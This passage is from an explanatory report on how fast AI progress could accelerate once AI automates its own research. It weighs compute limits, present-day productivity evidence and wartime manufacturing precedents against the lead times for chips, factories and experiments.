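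The range for the initial speedup comes mostly from the opinions of AI researchers, none of whom had worked under the conditions they were asked about. Five of them estimated how much full automation would speed up AI progress as a whole. Their answers averaged about fivefold, which Forethought converts into tenfold for software. Researchers interviewed for AI 2027 thought that having a tenth of the computing would make them only 40 percent slower. The CES formula with ρ = 0 and equal weights gives a drop of 68 percent, so these researchers considered computing less of a constraint than the formula implies.

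Forethought estimated about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that at least ten years would. A year of progress here means the combined gains from hardware and software in a year at recent rates. Forethought assumes that each supplied half of recent progress, so software alone would need to make six years' worth of software progress to produce three years of overall progress.

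These results depend almost entirely on the assumed initial speedup. Suppose software progress sped up on the first day and then stayed at that speed, without feedback. Fitting three years of progress into one would require a sixfold speedup, which has a 60 percent chance under Forethought's assumed range. Fitting in ten years would require a twentyfold speedup, which has a 17 percent chance. The full simulation, which includes feedback, gives 57 and 18 percent. Feedback makes some runs faster and others slower, but it hardly changes the odds over a year.

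That makes the ceiling in the CES formula very important. If ρ is −0.4, software progress can never go faster than 5.7 times its current pace, so three years of progress could not fit into one. If ρ is −0.2, 900 times the labor would speed up software progress tenfold, enough for five years of progress in one. There is little data to distinguish between these two values for AI research.

### How much AI speeds up research today

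AI's share of the work has grown quickly. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues report, AI wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems scored about 20 percent on a test of reproducing research results in 2024 and near the maximum 15 months later.

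OpenAI published a similar account in September 2026. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned at the same time that faster AI progress was creating new dangers and called for companies to slow down voluntarily. In July, OpenAI had said that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. Those systems now use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

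Having AI do a larger share of the work does not translate directly into faster progress. Anthropic employees estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. In a survey by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. Differences in the model and the kind of work may explain part of the gap, and both figures are self-reported.

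Even if we knew how much more productive staff had become, we wouldn't know how much faster AI was improving. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about ten times the productivity gain in the title, or roughly a fortyfold gain. Redwood thinks a fivefold speedup of the researchers' work would be enough. If hardware supplies half of AI progress, doubling the overall pace means tripling software progress. In the CES formula with equal weights on labor and computing, 40 times the labor triples software progress when ρ is about −0.5. At that value, software progress can't exceed four times today's pace, however much labor is added. Redwood's guess implies that labor matters more than computing, or can replace it very easily.

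Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the software loop would have to be to sustain its own acceleration. They used Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. At the threshold, where r is 1, those 6.5 points must raise research output 2.7-fold, or about 15 percent per point. The score of Anthropic's best model rose 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. Even if Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over that period, their productivity rose only about 9 percent per point. A rise of 15 percent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

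The loop was therefore too weak to sustain itself, and the true figure is probably lower than 9 percent, because staff productivity is only one part of research output. But the gain per point is rising, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

AI progress has already sped up once in recent years, but probably not because AI systems were doing the research. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two years before. The speedup began around April 2024, when labs were turning to models that reason at length before answering. Coding agents became widely available only later, and labs were adding chips the whole time.

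### How fast a takeoff could be on fixed chips

The case for a software explosion is strongest if it means a few years' progress within one year, after AI can do all the research. Software progress would have to be six times as fast for that year. This is consistent with researchers' opinions and with the weaker versions of the compute limit, but nobody has measured anything close to it. Forethought's 60 percent seems somewhat high, since a ρ of −0.4, well within the range for other industries, would rule it out.

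The skeptics' case better supports a limit on the speedup than no speedup. Even at ρ = −0.4, 900 times the labor would make software progress almost five times as fast. Only the strict version of their case, in which labor and full-size experiments must grow together, would stop AI from speeding up its own research. That version fits poorly with a decade in which algorithms kept improving while full-size experiments became rarer.

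Neither case supports what Bostrom calls a fast takeoff, lasting minutes to days. Forethought concludes that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as today, and perhaps ten times, but not thirty times without a fundamentally new approach to AI. Training runs also take about three months. Labs can improve a finished model in the meantime, but nobody knows by how much. Most of the evidence on both sides is consistent with a transition of months to a few years, which Bostrom calls moderate.

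The chips would not be fixed either. In the CES formula, doubling the computing for experiments doubles the ceiling. The committed pipeline alone would more than double the world's AI hardware in the year after a jump in December 2026. A lab short of computing for experiments could also move chips from other uses.

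## Could emergency effort or advanced AI shorten the lead times?

Under ordinary business conditions, TSMC needs three to five years for a new chip factory. After a sudden AI advance, governments and AI companies might spend far more, change the law, or use the AI to reduce the delays. More money helps most where suppliers are afraid to invest, legal changes where builders are waiting for permits, and AI where skilled people are scarce. None of these does much to shorten the months it takes to process a wafer.

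### Five causes of delay

| Cause | Example | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | In the 2010s American chip factories took about nine months longer than Taiwanese ones, which VerWey attributes to regulation | Law: agencies could review a factory's permits together |
| Queueing | A factory can build a large transformer in about a year, but American buyers waited nearly two and a half | Money, for the buyer who pays most |
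| Cautious investment | Memory makers postpone factories because earlier booms ended in gluts | Money: customers can pay in advance |
| Labor | Transformer makers can't hire enough people to add a shift | Intelligence: an AI could instruct new workers |
| Physical process | An advanced wafer spends 14 to 20 weeks in production | Intelligence, a little: a chip design with fewer layers needs fewer steps |

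Most waits have more than one cause. The queue for transformers, for example, exists because manufacturers were slow to invest and then couldn't find workers.

### What money and law have done so far

TSMC's suppliers say that crews work around the clock at nearly all of its new packaging sites. A site that switches from a 40-hour week to continuous work has about four times as many working hours. This speeds up only the tasks that were waiting for workers, and the packaging machines still have to arrive. TSMC has expanded its packaging faster than DIGITIMES forecast in 2025, but nobody has published how much night shifts contributed. SK Hynix, whose customers were just as impatient, brought forward its first Yongin cleanroom by only three months.

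Much of the spending on AI hardware has only moved one buyer ahead of another. Early payments for transformer slots, Google's turbine deposits and Nvidia's packaging reservations all secure supply that, in the short run, another buyer loses. Spending increases total supply only if it leads a supplier to build capacity it would not otherwise have built, as prepayment for a memory production line can, and only once that capacity opens.

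Legal changes have been more modest. The Texas rules for large customers could reduce speculative applications for grid connections, but they don't increase the supply of transformers. Faster permits might save more time, since American chip factories that matched Taiwan's schedule would finish nine to 19 months sooner. Extra spending does not reliably secure permission. Oracle switched to cleaner fuel cells in New Mexico, but the state still did not let the gas pipeline cross public land.

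### What wartime mobilization achieved

The United States expanded two complex industries very quickly during the Second World War.

| Year | Military aircraft accepted | Merchant ships delivered (million tons of cargo capacity) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | |
| 1941 | 19,445 | |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 8.1 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 19.3 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 16.4 |

The aircraft numbers come from *Aircraft and Equipment*, an official tally of the planes that the military accepted from factories, and the shipping numbers from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* (1945). Aircraft output rose almost eightfold in two years. TSMC's packaging capacity rose nearly fivefold in the two years after the end of 2023, without a war economy.

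Monthly deliveries of merchant shipping rose sixfold during 1942, from 198,000 tons in January to 1.2 million in December, and reached 2.06 million in December 1943, about ten times the January 1942 figure. Total shipyard employment, including naval work, roughly tripled over the same period.

Much of the new tonnage was Liberty ships, plain cargo vessels that many yards built to one design. The nine yards that delivered at least 100 of them averaged 237 days from keel laying to delivery for their first ship and 59 days for their 41st to 50th. One yard finished a ship in 21 days. Thompson (1999), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, notes that output per worker also rose about 40 percent a year.

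The building times fell partly because they were counted from the laying of the keel, and yards assembled large sections of a ship on land before then, sometimes including the whole deckhouse. At the nine yards, the time per ship fell by 71 percent between the first ten ships and the fifth ten, but the labor per ship fell by only 38 percent. The rest of the gain must have come from doing more of the work in parallel, or before the keel was laid.

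The United States also had a head start when it entered the war in December 1941. Shipyard employment had already risen from 168,000 in June 1940 to 556,000 that month, and the first Liberty ship had been launched in September 1941. The first two years of wartime output therefore drew on something like a committed pipeline.

As the yards expanded, the shortage moved to steel, much as shortages have moved from one input to another in AI hardware. Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 2* (2021), a naval history blog post, describes a New Orleans yard that the industrialist Andrew Higgins designed to produce 195 Liberty ships in 1943 on moving assembly lines. The government canceled the yard in July 1942, before it was finished, because the country didn't have enough steel to keep its existing yards fully busy.

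Aircraft makers took longer to reach their best methods. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, dates the constantly moving assembly line to 1944, although some factories had lines earlier. Ford's huge bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, had an assembly line from the start, but it began producing later than most aircraft companies did because car-making methods were hard to adapt. It became the leading example of mass production only in 1944 and 1945.

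### What would carry over to chipmaking

The wartime methods would probably work best for transformers and data centers. Liberty yards improved by building the same ship repeatedly, and transformer makers could improve the same way if buyers accepted standard designs. Patel expects rows of servers to be assembled in factories, which would follow the shipyards' method of building in large sections.

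Chip factories have fewer idle hours to use in an emergency. Oregon Shipbuilding was working 24 hours a day, seven days a week, and launching two ships a week by February 1942, according to Time's *U.S. at War*. SK Hynix already runs its factories around the clock, so a government could not get more memory by ordering a night shift.

Chipmaking also has far fewer suppliers to call on than the wartime aircraft industry did. *The Production Record* gives one estimate of more than 162,000 aircraft subcontractors. Many came from the car industry and became available when the government sharply cut civilian production. ASML has no such reserve, because no neighboring industry has idle people who could make the mirrors for its EUV machines.

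A government could order chipmakers to stop serving civilian customers such as phone makers. AI companies would then get those customers' wafers within months, without having to outbid them, but this would be a one-time gain.

Another wartime measure was to stop changing the product. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that switching to a new ship model slowed deliveries, however many workers a yard had. An emergency program could keep memory makers on the same product for several years to avoid their frequent changeovers, but newer chips would then lack the speed and capacity of later memory generations. The air forces avoided this tradeoff by mass-producing a basic plane and altering it afterwards at as many as 28 modification centers, but a finished chip can't be altered that way.

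These differences make the aircraft record a doubtful guide to how fast EUV machine production could grow. Aircraft output more than tripled between 1940 and 1941, while ASML plans to add about 30 percent a year. ASML could surely expand faster in an emergency, but its mirrors would have to be made by people who take a long time to train.

### AI as planner and foreman

Advanced AI could help before there were many robots by planning the work and telling people how to do it. Forethought expects that companies trying to speed up AI progress would look for ways around the time lags, such as inventing faster methods of building chip factories. But planning alone doesn't shorten the time a wafer spends in the machines.

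The wartime record suggests that an AI might help more by supervising than by calculating. A study quoted in *The Production Record* concluded that the time needed to expand management was "one of the principal factors limiting the speed of the wartime expansion." The five leading aircraft makers started with only a few experienced managers and engineers, and their average workforce grew from 3,500 at the end of 1938 to more than 100,000 five years later. If an AI could supervise, a company could put a copy on every building site the same day.

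An AI could also guide unskilled workers. Someone wearing a camera and a headset could wire an electrical cabinet while the AI explained each step and checked the result. Aircraft factories did something similar in World War II by breaking skilled jobs into simple ones, so they could hire people they had no time to train for the skilled work. Between July 1941 and July 1944, daily airframe output per worker rose from 1.05 to 2.70 pounds. Better tools account for much of that gain, but it shows how much an inexperienced workforce can improve. Building data centers on the scale that AI companies want could take hundreds of thousands of workers, so even a smaller gain would matter.

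AI systems in 2026 were not ready for this. Binder wrote in August that attempts to automate Binder's own job had failed, and compared watching Claude run a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand. Many American states also require licensed electricians, so those laws would have to change. The jobs that matter most for chips would be the hardest to teach. Forethought points out that chip researchers often pass their knowledge from master to apprentice, which leaves AI companies little data to train on. An AI could learn by watching the experts at Zeiss, but Zeiss would have to allow it, and the learning would take as long as the work itself.

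### Robots that build factories

Robots could remove the labor shortage altogether. Binder's estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output in about a year depends on assumptions set out in Binder's longer study, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The study assumes that robots and AI do every job, that every industry keeps its current production methods, and that the economy makes mostly machinery, metal and buildings instead of consumer goods. It also assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and replaces human labor worth about $260,000 a year if it works nearly all the time.

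If this economy ran its machines almost nonstop, its output would double in about 11 months, before allowing for construction delays. If machines ran only as much as they do today, and robots and computing both cost ten times as much, doubling would take just over two years. Binder notes that Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who also assumed full automation, reached a similar result in their 2025 work for Forethought on an industrial explosion.

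Binder allows three to six months to build a factory, about the pace of Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which took 168 days. That is plausible for a car plant, but most of a chip factory's lead time goes to installing machines and raising production. Suppose robots put up the building in 168 days. At the pace of TSMC's second Arizona factory, installing the machines and starting volume production would take at least another 15 months, and the ramp would take a year or more after that. The minimum total would be about 33 months, only slightly less than TSMC's minimum of three years. To shorten the lead time much further, robots would also have to speed up the installation and the ramp.

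Long lead times are especially costly in an economy that doubles every year. A chipmaker whose factories took four years to build would have to start building each one when demand was a sixteenth of what it would be when the factory opened. At any moment, it would have 15 times as much capacity under construction as in use. If the factories took six months, the capacity under construction would be less than half the capacity in use.

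A reader of Binder's study suggested that leading-edge chips might be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment the economy needs, so the economy could make up for long lead times by building more chip factories. That is a good answer for an economy already reorganized for growth, but a weaker one for the first few years, when somebody still has to produce the EUV machines. Binder acknowledged not having looked into chips in detail and said that the broad industry categories in the data might hide a shortage.

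Many economists doubt that such growth would happen. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement to "weak links", steps in production that hold back all the others. In a model by the growth economists Jones and Tonetti, automation spreads gradually through the economy, and according to Coey, AI raises output only about 4 percent by 2040. Binder starts from full automation, so the two results are not directly comparable.

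Binder considers a case in which AI cannot do everything. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labor ran short again. This holds if most people can do the remaining task. If that task is coating mirrors for lithography machines, the freed workers would need years of training, and labor would run short much sooner.

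Companies would also have to build the robots first. Binder expects production to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. If AI capability jumped in December 2026, robots would therefore do little to help build chip factories ordered right away, but they could help a great deal with those ordered around 2030.

### The limit from experiments

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that a superintelligent system would choose better ideas to test but could not make the tests run faster. Major breakthroughs that depend on physical experiments would therefore still take months to years.

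In Luuk's model, an agent faces a pool of ideas, a share *r* of which would work. With probability β (beta), which stands for intelligence, it picks the best available idea. Otherwise it picks one at random. Its chance of picking a working idea is therefore β + (1 − β)*r*, and the speed advantage of a smarter agent over an ordinary one is

M = [β₁ + (1 − β₁)*r*] / [β₂ + (1 − β₂)*r*]

where β₁ belongs to the smarter agent and β₂ to the ordinary one. Luuk mostly compares a β of 0.9 with a β of 0.1.

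| Share of ideas that work | Speed advantage of the smarter agent |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 4.8 times |
| 1% | 8.3 times |
| Almost none | 9 times |

The advantage cannot exceed β₁/β₂, which is 9 in this example. We can infer little about real AI from this limit, because Luuk chose the values of β. If the ordinary agent's β were 0.009, the limit would be 100. The minimum time that the tests take is a more robust result. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each took one.

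The simulated agents test one idea at a time, whereas a chipmaker can try many at once on different wafers. Parallel testing can make up for poorer guesses, but it can't help when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one. If engineers needed five such rounds to perfect a new process, and each round took a full 14 to 20 weeks of wafer production, they would finish in 70 to 100 weeks. An AI that needed only two rounds would finish in 28 to 40 weeks, and could save more time by testing a few production steps without completing the wafer.

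This argument applies mainly to new technology, such as a replacement for EUV lithography, because copying an existing factory requires few discoveries. Luuk's simulations include a similar case, in which the agents already have most of the knowledge they need and meet no dead ends. The smarter agent was only 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary one in that case, because the ordinary agent wasted little time. Similarly, an AI building another 3-nanometer factory would know what to do but would still have to wait for the machines.

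Luuk also simulated rules that made agents wait for approval at certain steps. In the simulation with fast tests, these rules cut the smarter agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because an agent that wastes little time on bad ideas spends a larger share of its time waiting for permission. Similarly, if AI halved the planning and building time of a construction project, a nine-month permit delay would take up a larger share of the schedule, and faster permits would matter more than they do today.
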